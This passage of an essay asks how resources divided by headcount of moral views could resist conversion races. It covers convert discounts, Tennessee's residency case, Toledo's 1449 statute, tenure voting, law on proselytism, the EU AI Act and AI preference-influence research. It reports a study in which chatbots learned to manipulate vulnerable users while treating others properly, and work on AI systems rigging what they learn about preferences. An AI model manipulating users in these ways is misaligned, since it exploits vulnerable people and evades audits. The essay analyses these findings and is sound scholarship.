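The simplest version is a sudden threshold, where a convert counts for nothing until, say, ten years have passed and then counts fully. Two people who converted a week apart could then count for one and zero, so groups would rush conversions to meet the cutoff or lie about dates. A gradual rise avoids this jump. If a convert's weight w rises by 0.1 each year, converting a week earlier changes it by only about 0.002.

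Officials could instead count adherents every year for ten years and average the results. Someone who switches once, halfway through, would be counted five times for each view, as if divided equally between them. Officials wouldn't need to know who converted or when, and each count could be a random survey. Averaging also reduces the reward for having children. If the twenty conservationists raised 25 children who entered the count halfway through the decade, their average share would be 28%, compared with 36% in the final count.

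An average has the weakness of including temporary adherents. A group that paid someone to join for five years would keep half of that person's share even if they left as soon as the payments stopped. It would keep nothing under a waiting period that restarts whenever someone leaves.

### How small the fraction would have to be

If a recent convert counts as a fraction w of a person, persuasion is still profitable when w times the resources that one more full adherent brings in exceeds the cost of a convert. Suppose a full adherent brings in 1,000,000 and a convert costs 100. A recent convert then brings in 500,000 if w is one half and 10,000 if w is one hundredth. Recruiting becomes unprofitable only when w falls below 0.0001, where ten thousand converts together count as less than one person. If w rose steadily from zero to one over the ten years after conversion, it would pass 0.0001 in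 about nine hours.

A moderate discount would still help somewhat. Some people are very hard to persuade, and with w at one half, campaigners would give up on anyone who cost more than 500,000 to win. A waiting period also makes converts more expensive if they have to stay until it ends. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 15% of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained after five to ten months. At that rate, a campaign would need roughly seven times as many conversations for the same lasting effect, which might raise the cost of a convert from 100 to 700. Groups would also have more reason to keep their converts, by giving them a community or making it painful to leave.

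If groups received an income every year instead of a single allocation, a waiting period for new converts would matter less. If a convert's weight rose steadily from zero to full over ten years, the group would lose five years' worth of that convert's share. For a convert who stays for fifty years, that is a tenth of the total.

If there is a single count on a known date, the discount mainly makes groups campaign earlier. With a count in 2050 and a ten-year threshold, they will campaign hardest just before 2040 instead of just before 2050. Converts would at least have ten years to hear the other side, provided that anyone who returns to their old view counts toward it immediately. If the government announced the scheme in 2045, nobody who converted after the announcement could complete the ten years before the count, so the threshold would work as a permanent cutoff in 2040.

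### What happens to the rest of the convert

Even a severe discount can fail if the missing fraction of each convert is credited to neither view. Cancelling forced conversions raises the same problem. If ten people switch between two views with 50 adherents each and then count for neither, the gaining view's share still rises to 55.6%, compared with 60% if they count in full. Its share stays at 50% only if the ten remain credited to their old view.

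Large groups benefit most from this loophole. In a big population, a group with share s gains about s + w(1 − s) of the full prize for each person it takes from a rival. With w at zero, a group that has half of all adherents still gains half the prize. In the example with a prize of 1,000,000 and a cost of 100, that is 500,000 per convert, so no discount could deter it. The group could also gain by persuading a rival's adherents to join some third view, since that would remove them from the count for as long as their wait lasted.

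Crediting the missing fraction of each recent convert to their old view closes the loophole. The discount then becomes a partial clawback that ends with the waiting period, and like any clawback, it needs a record of each convert's former view. The settlers would keep galaxies for every former settler they could identify, which would give them a reason to list people who had left.

### Tennessee's one-year wait

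Governments have defended waiting periods as protection against fraud. Tennessee used to register only voters who, by the next election, would have lived in the state for a year and in their county for three months. On 1 July 1970, a registrar turned away James Blumstein, who had moved to Nashville in June. In *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down both requirements by six votes to one.

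Tennessee said it feared "colonization", in which outsiders falsely claim to live in a place to swing its elections. The Court agreed that preventing this was a compelling aim, but found that the wait did little to achieve it. Voters swore to their residence, and nothing suggested that officials routinely checked. Someone willing to swear falsely to living in Tennessee would as readily swear to having lived there for a year, so the rule stopped only honest newcomers. Officials could instead compare their voter rolls with those from a voter's previous home, or check housing, jobs and driving licences. The Court thought thirty days was ample time for this.

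A convert discount has a similar weakness. A group that pays someone to profess a view can also pay them to say they have held it since childhood, while a sincere convert who gives the true date counts for less. The Court's alternative is harder to copy here, because a driving licence is good evidence that someone lives in Nashville, but nobody has a comparable document for a belief about distant galaxies. Years of consistent behaviour may be the best evidence available, which is a reason to have some waiting period, but also to shorten it for anyone who can show their sincerity in another way.

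Tennessee also argued that long-standing residents would vote more intelligently and have the community's interests at heart. The Court replied that many long-standing residents know nothing about the issues, and that a state can't exclude newcomers because of how they may vote. The point about knowledge applies at least as well to moral views, since a convert has usually considered two views, whereas someone who grew up with one may never have examined it.

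Chief Justice Burger, who dissented, compared the waiting period for new residents to a minimum voting age. Both exclude some informed people and admit some uninformed ones, and he thought the line had to go somewhere. The majority had distinguished the two kinds of rule in a footnote about driving licences. An age limit applies to every resident, new or long-standing, while a residence period penalises only people who have moved. A waiting period for converts is like the residence rule, because many people never convert. Lifelong adherents could therefore vote for a long wait that would never apply to them.

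### New views and early teaching

A discount would treat sincere converts as if they were less committed to their views. Someone who becomes a conservationist after years of thought means it as much as a conservationist born to conservationist parents, but would have less say over what happens to the galaxies.

Counting recent converts for less would put new ideas at the greatest disadvantage. Suppose that twenty out of 100 people hold a view first proposed five years before the count. All twenty are recent converts, so they would count as ten people at most if a convert's weight rose steadily from zero to full over ten years, and as none if converts counted only after ten years. An old view with twenty lifelong adherents would keep its full weight, even if its arguments were poor.

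The rule also rewards groups for teaching children early. A person brought up as a settler could enter adulthood with full weight, while someone who chose the same view at 30 would wait until 40. Officials could count only the years after a person turns 18, so a lifelong settler and someone who converted at 18 would both reach full weight at 28. This would remove the head start from childhood teaching, but people who changed their minds later would still have to wait. It would also reduce the influence of all young adults, who will live with the result longest.

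### Toledo in 1449

Spain's purity-of-blood statutes show how suspicion of converts can turn into permanent exclusion. In January 1449 Álvaro de Luna, the king's chief minister, demanded money from Toledo for a war, and Alonso Cota, a merchant from a family of converted Jews, took charge of collecting it. Rioters attacked Cota's house, and rebels led by Pero Sarmiento took over the city. In June they issued the *Sentencia-Estatuto de Toledo*, a decree barring Christians of Jewish descent from holding office and from testifying against "Old Christians". The rebels accused these conversos of practising Judaism in secret and of ruining the city while in office. They also claimed that Toledo's Jews had let Muslim invaders into the city some seven centuries earlier.

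Many of the conversos the decree excluded had been Christians from birth, because the mass baptisms under threat had begun 58 years earlier. Tritle (2023) points out in *Before “purity of blood”* that the decree covered conversos "past and present and future". It amounted to a convert discount with w fixed permanently at zero, and children inherited that discount from their parents.

Historians often call this decree the first purity-of-blood statute, although Tritle notes that it mentions blood only once, in an accusation of violence. The rebels drew on a general suspicion of new converts and on older hostility to Jews. They may also have had a practical motive. Tritle cites Vidal Doval's argument that a small group of Old Christians was protecting its interests against well-connected conversos, who competed with it for lucrative posts as public notaries.

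The decree lapsed about a year later, when the king retook the city, but according to Amrán (2016) it became the main inspiration for later statutes. In 1547 Toledo's cathedral chapter restricted its posts to Old Christians with no Jewish, Muslim or heretic ancestors, and in the 1560s the Crown imposed a statute on the city council. Despite these rules, conversos still held places in both bodies, according to *Pure Blood Statutes in Sixteenth Century Toledo*.

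A ten-year wait for converts to any view would be far milder than these statutes, and it wouldn't single out one people. But longer-standing adherents would have a reason to extend the wait, because each extra year would raise their share. They could always claim that converts were secretly loyal to their old view, which converts would find almost impossible to disprove. It would therefore be safer to fix the length of the wait before anyone knew which views would grow, and to rule out passing it on to converts' children.

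### Shares that gain votes with age

Some companies already give newcomers less weight through tenure voting, in which a share gains extra votes once the same owner has held it for long enough. *Increased Multiple Voting*, a list kept by Italy's market regulator, CONSOB, names 70 companies whose shares can gain a second vote after 24 months on a special register. Twelve of them add another vote each year after that, in most cases up to a total of ten. A new owner's share therefore starts with half the votes of the longest-held shares, or as little as a tenth.

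Counting from the date of registration avoids arguments about the past, but it penalises people who never registered. In the United States, brokers hold most shares for their customers, so companies struggle to tell how long each customer has owned them. *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* explains that companies commonly give all such shares the lower number of votes. Under a register of moral views, a lifelong conservationist who had never signed up could similarly be treated as a recent convert.

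France tried tenure voting on a larger scale. The Florange Act of 2014 gave double votes to registered shares held for at least two years, unless a company's shareholders opted out by a two-thirds vote at its annual meeting. Bourveau, Brochet and Garel (2018), in *The Effect of Tenure-Based Voting Rights on Stock Market Attractiveness*, studied 258 French companies, of which 86 had not previously had double votes. Of those 86, 59 opted out. In those that did not, the proportion of shares held by foreign institutions fell by about 2.2 percentage points compared with other companies, from a typical level of around 20%. These institutions tended to be long-term investors, whom tenure voting is supposed to attract.

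The fall was concentrated in companies where one owner held at least 20% of the shares. Large owners had reason to favour the new rule because it could give them more votes. Vincent Bolloré, who held 14.5% of Vivendi's shares, campaigned against opting out. The attempt to opt out failed, which left him with considerably more votes. A later version of the study, *The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights*, found that insiders and families increased their holdings in companies that adopted double votes by default, and that these companies' shares performed worse than those of companies that opted out.

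Other researchers who studied the same law disagree about how it affected companies' value. Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2018), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, found no significant effect on valuations. Belot, Ginglinger and Starks (2024), in *Encouraging long-term shareholders*, found that the market reacted badly to companies that opted out and well to those that newly adopted double votes.

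It is also unclear whether tenure voting makes people hold shares for longer. The best-known American study, by Lynne Dallas and Jordan Barry, covered only twelve companies. Existing long-term owners gained power, but long-term ownership declined, and six of the companies later dropped the system. In *How Tenure-Based Voting Regimes Affect Minority Shareholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Maria Lucia Passador reports a more favourable result for Italy. Among 412 listed companies between 2013 and 2022, those with tenure voting had more stable ownership, but they also paid about 14% less in dividends, which may suit a controlling family better than a small investor. Companies with committed owners may also have been more likely to adopt the system in the first place. A convert discount would likewise benefit long-established views immediately, whether or not it changed how anybody campaigned.

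Tenure voting changes only shareholders' votes, not their claims on profits, whereas a convert discount would change how resources are divided. A rule closer to tenure voting might work better, with each view keeping its share but recent converts having less say over how their new view uses it. This would help protect a small group with a large frozen share from a takeover. Suppose thirty settlers join the twenty conservationists to vote for settling the group's 200 galaxies. With equal votes, the settlers win by 30 to 20. If a newcomer's vote starts at a tenth of a full vote and grows by a tenth each year, the settlers begin with the equivalent of three votes and need nearly six years to draw level.

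Counting recent converts for less would also protect a group's leaders from its own members. In simulated contests for control of a company, *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* found that managers who held 20% to 30% of the shares long term could hold off a determined challenger. The founders of a moral movement could use the same advantage to block a change that most of its members sincerely wanted.

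## Can the forming of beliefs be protected?

A frozen count or a convert discount treats two people who convert on the same day alike, even if an honest argument persuaded one and a trick persuaded the other. A rule could instead count only the views that people formed fairly, but somebody would then have to define which kinds of influence are fair. Philosophers, courts and AI companies have all tried to do this.

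### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, take from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum the view that manipulation differs from rational persuasion in being hidden. On this view, people who change their minds for reasons they understand can stand by their new beliefs, while those who discover they were manipulated feel "played" and can't make sense of their own motives.

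Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle thinks manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. Someone can do this openly, for example by trying to make another person feel guiltier than they should. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators choose whatever method will work, without caring whether it helps the other person see a good reason to agree.

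These accounts conflict on some sound arguments. Suppose the utilitarians' AI has fifty sound arguments for filling galaxies with happy minds. It learns that Maria's father has just died, and predicts that she will respond best to the argument that digital minds need not grow old. The argument is relevant, and she is free to examine it. But the AI chose it over the other forty-nine only because it seemed most likely to persuade her.

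Susser and colleagues would ask whether the campaign hid anything. Maria can see the argument but not why she was sent it, so a notice explaining why might be enough to clear the campaign. Noggle's answer depends on what the campaigners think. If they believe grief helps her appreciate a good point, they haven't manipulated her, but if they expect grief to make her overrate it, they have. Klenk would call this manipulation because nobody cared whether the argument gave her a good reason.

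It would be hard to base a headcount on any of these accounts. Groups could satisfy a disclosure rule with small print. Sincere zealots would pass Noggle's test, and a conversion race would attract many of them. Klenk's account comes closest to what seems objectionable about such a race, in which groups choose arguments by how many adherents they bring in. It would also rule out the model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick the most persuasive replies, even if every reply were true. But it would rule out a lot of ordinary advertising and many courtroom speeches as well. Jones and Bergen suspect that there is often no clear line, for instance when someone builds a case by choosing which facts to mention.

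### What missionaries may legally do

International law is clearer about force than about trickery. Article 18(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. In 1993 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said this covers threats of violence or punishment, and also policies that pressure people by restricting their access to schools, medical care or jobs. The Committee reads "belief" broadly enough to include atheism, so many moral outlooks would probably qualify. It also holds that nobody may force people to reveal their beliefs, so a count of adherents would have to let people decline to answer.

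The European Court of Human Rights has considered milder kinds of influence. In March 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife called on a woman in Sitia, Crete, and talked to her about their faith. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police. Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis under a 1930s law against proselytism, which prohibited attempts to undermine other people's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety.

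In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found by six votes to three that Greece had violated Minos Kokkinakis's freedom of religion by convicting him of proselytism. It held that this freedom includes, in principle, the right to try to convince one's neighbour, since otherwise the freedom to change religion would mean little. But it distinguished this from improper proselytism, such as offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting pressure on people in distress, or using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had repeated the words of the law without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

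The judges saw the doorstep conversation very differently. One dissenter described Kokkinakis as a hardened specialist in conversion and the cantor's wife as his ideal victim. Judge Martens agreed with the majority that Greece had violated the Convention but went further, arguing that a state that must be neutral about religion has no standard for deciding which attempts to convert people are proper.

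*Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) concerned three Pentecostal air force officers who had preached to airmen under their command and to civilians. The Court accepted their convictions for preaching to the airmen, because a junior may find it hard to walk away from a superior's conversation, and so a discussion that would be harmless between civilians can amount to harassment in the armed forces. It found that the convictions for preaching to civilians violated the officers' rights. One civilian was distressed because her marriage was breaking down, but the Court did not think she had needed special protection, and noted that she had later managed to leave the church.

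By these standards, paying Maria to become a utilitarian would be improper, but choosing a true argument to suit her grief might well be allowed. *Larissis* may be the more useful precedent for a headcount, because a court can establish who had power over whom without assessing anyone's arguments. The same reasoning could apply to employers and landlords, and perhaps to an AI adviser that someone has come to depend on.

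### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025 and remain in force in late 2026. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

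The ban would cover some campaigns in a conversion race, such as one in which a chatbot posed as a listener's dead father. It probably wouldn't cover Maria's case, because her AI persuader told her nothing false and, according to the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

The Act also requires significant harm. It includes harm to groups, so the settlers could say that they lose ten galaxies with each person who joins the utilitarians. But they lose just as much when someone leaves after honest reflection, so harm can't help a court separate fair conversions from unfair ones. The court would have to rely on whether the technique was manipulative. Because the Act covers only AI systems, a human missionary could use the same technique without breaking it.

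### What AI companies ask of their models

Developers' own rules apply to everyday conversations that regulators never see. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its public guidance for its models around five values. One is human agency, meaning strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the models should approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side, and shouldn't tell users whatever they seem to want to hear. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a red line against using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates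 Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the red lines have not changed.

According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, such as likely regret after sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has already made.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude, the company's AI model, may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not bribe people to believe something, exploit psychological weaknesses, or create a false impression through selective emphasis. Anthropic says Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting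 its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society.

Under these rules, Claude could mention to Maria that digital minds need not grow old, since this is accurate and relevant, but it would also have to tell her enough of the other side to avoid leaving her with a false picture.

The rules do much less to stop a group that openly uses AI to campaign. Anthropic applies its honesty principles only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can write a persuasive essay on request without breaking them. Separate rules about avoiding harm determine whether Claude may help someone manipulate a third person. OpenAI's models can take a side when asked. A group could also train its own model and ignore every company's rules.

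The models also don't always follow the rules. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the guidance. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and says that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

### Separating reflection from competition

Christiano has proposed a more ambitious way to protect people's thinking. He contrasts deliberation, in which people work out what they want and try to resolve disagreements, with competition, such as making money, fighting wars and advertising. He worries that AI will speed up competition until people adopt whichever ideologies spread best. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that might give one an advantage.

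Instead, Alice and Bob could each leave the competition to AI systems that reliably serve them. These systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Alice and Bob could take ten years or even a generation to reflect, then tell their systems how to use whatever the systems had gained. If the systems protected them well enough, Alice and Bob's conclusions wouldn't depend much on the competition.

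Christiano admits that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition, and he sees no clean solution to this problem. People need to hear one another's experiences and arguments to think well. But when Alice and Bob talk, each has a motive to leave things out, mislead the other and play on the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become smarter faster than the other, which might mean relying on AI systems that neither should trust.

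A headcount rule would make the problem worse. In Christiano's ideal case, Alice's conclusions don't affect how many resources she has. Under a headcount rule, people's conclusions determine every view's share. The settlers' AI systems were supposed to protect reflection from competition, but they would gain most by interfering with it, by talking to conservationists who were trying to think.

Christiano suggests two partial remedies. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they were ready. They could also agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, preferably before either became suspicious of the other. He expects problems with both. After a long separation, Alice can't rule out that Bob has decided to treat her as an enemy. And people who have money for advertisements, or views that sound best in a shouting match, may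 use those advantages while they still can.

Wei Dai doubted that people could deliberate at all if persuasion became powerful enough. Listeners would have no way to tell whether a person, or an AI speaking for that person, was reasoning honestly or trying to manipulate them. Small communities whose members trusted one another could still make progress, but outsiders would be afraid to listen to what they had learned. For example, if the conservationists discovered that digital minds feel nothing, the utilitarians would want to know, but they would have good reason to suspect a trick.

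The two also disagreed about how much is at stake. Wei Dai guessed that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed about a fifth. Christiano thought much of that loss would come from people locking in a poor view, and he was most inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Under a headcount rule, such a restriction could forbid people from promising their galaxies to a view before the count. This would reduce the harm from a hasty conversion, even if it didn't prevent it.

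### Counting the views people would have held

Officials could try to count the views people would have held if there had been no race. Suppose the 20 undecided people would have split evenly, but a big campaign wins 15 of them for the utilitarians. Officials would still credit the utilitarians with only ten. Like a complete clawback, this would leave groups nothing to gain by campaigning. In principle it is the best safeguard, because it does this without fixing everyone's views as of one date.

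A similar problem arises in AI systems that learn what people want while also acting on it. Changing people's preferences may be easier for such a system than satisfying them. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues defined two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the system can't steer it towards goals that are easier to achieve. It is uninfluenceable if its outcome depends only on facts about the world that the system's actions don't affect. An ordinary headcount has neither property, because campaigns change the beliefs it measures. A count of what people would have believed without the race has both, but only if there is a definite fact about that.

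Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt suggested in 2022 that designers mark things such as a user's preferences as delicate, meaning that an AI shouldn't use them as a means to its ends. The designers would then reward the AI only for results it achieves by other routes. A system that recommends videos would be rewarded for finding ones that suit a viewer's existing tastes, but not for changing those tastes.

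This is harder to apply to a headcount, because campaigns gain shares only by changing beliefs. If officials gave no credit for changed beliefs, honest arguments would earn as little as tricks, much as under a complete clawback. To reward only honest arguments, officials would have to distinguish beliefs changed by reasons from beliefs changed in any other way, so they would need an account of manipulation after all.

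Micah Carroll and colleagues asked in 2024 what an AI should aim for when it can change the preferences of the people it serves. They compared eight possible standards, including what people wanted at the start, what they want at the end, and what they would have come to want without the AI. They concluded that each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

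The same choice arises with a headcount. Suppose a settler becomes a conservationist after reading a book that a conservationist group paid an author to write in the hope of winning converts. Without the race, the book would not have been written when it was, but the settler might have converted anyway, because the author wrote it ten years later or because the settler married a conservationist. "Without the race" could mean a world with no campaigns of any kind, a world with as many missionaries as there were in 2020, or a world in which nobody had thought of dividing the cosmos by headcount. The settler might hold a different view in each.

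Each of these worlds also favours some views over others. People who hear no campaigns still learn values from their parents, schools and friends, so a count of what people would believe without campaigns would favour the views held by the most parents and teachers. It would also give nothing to a view that somebody first thought of while working for a campaign, however good the view was.

Officials could avoid guessing about individuals by banning campaigns in a few randomly chosen towns, recording what percentage of people there held each view on the count date, and applying those percentages to everyone. If ten of the 100 people lived in those towns, each of them would decide the use of 100 galaxies instead of ten. Rivals would then have ten times as much reason to reach them in secret, and the other 90 people would have no say. Even if the campaigners obeyed the ban, people elsewhere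 could still pass on the campaigns' arguments to relatives in those towns or to anyone there they spoke to by phone.

An AI could instead predict what each person would have believed. But groups would then compete to influence the AI's makers, and people who disagreed with the prediction could not prove it wrong. The AI would also be treating a prediction about someone's mind as that person's decision, which OpenAI tells its models not to do.

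### Who would judge?

If the count of adherents depends on whether they were persuaded fairly, every group will have a reason to call its rivals manipulative, and many of its members will sincerely believe it. Settlers who can't imagine a well-informed person wanting galaxies full of digital minds will assume that anyone who does has been tricked. The utilitarians will suspect that settlers cling to familiar lives because nobody has let them hear the alternative.

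Even impartial judges would make many mistakes. Suppose one conversion in ten results from manipulation and judges are right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 conversions, they would correctly cancel 90 and wrongly cancel another 90, so half of the cancelled conversions would have been fair. Ten manipulated conversions would still count. The judges would also have to ask people how they came to believe what they do, and by the Human Rights Committee's reasoning, people could refuse to answer.

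Looking for patterns across many conversations might not be enough. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. An auditor who sampled a few hundred conversations would find perhaps half a dozen bad ones, and a campaign could dismiss those as accidents.

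Judges would find it easier to enforce rules about methods that they can recognise without deciding whose view is right. Such rules could prohibit payments, false statements about checkable facts, and appeals by people with power over the listener. They could also require campaigns to reveal who paid for a message and what personal information they used to choose it. Judges could test their own impartiality by reading transcripts with the names of the rival views swapped. This works well for a case about payment or a hidden sponsor, but badly for a case like Maria's, because whether her grief distorted her judgment depends partly on how good the argument was.

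Such rules would stop only the crudest manipulation. But the groups might accept them, even though they would probably never agree on a general definition of a fairly formed belief, because each would want protection from the others' bribes and lies.

### Limits on speech

Officials could refuse to count a manipulated convert without punishing the speaker, so this remedy restricts speech less than the Greek law did. But as with forced conversions, it could override a view the convert now sincerely holds.

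Judges could enforce a spending limit without examining anybody's mind, but courts disagree about whether governments may impose one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on what candidates and their supporters could spend in federal elections, reasoning that people who can spend less can communicate less. European judges have been more willing to accept restrictions. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which had stopped the group Animal Defenders International from broadcasting a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that the ban protected public debate from wealthy interests, and noted that the group could still use other media.

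AI makes spending limits less effective. If an AI conversation costs two pence, a campaign with a limit of £1 million could still hold fifty million of them. Letting campaigns talk only to people who had asked to hear from them might work better. Campaigns could still publish whatever they liked. But groups would urge their own adherents never to ask to hear from rivals, and people who had heard only one view would be the least likely to ask for another.
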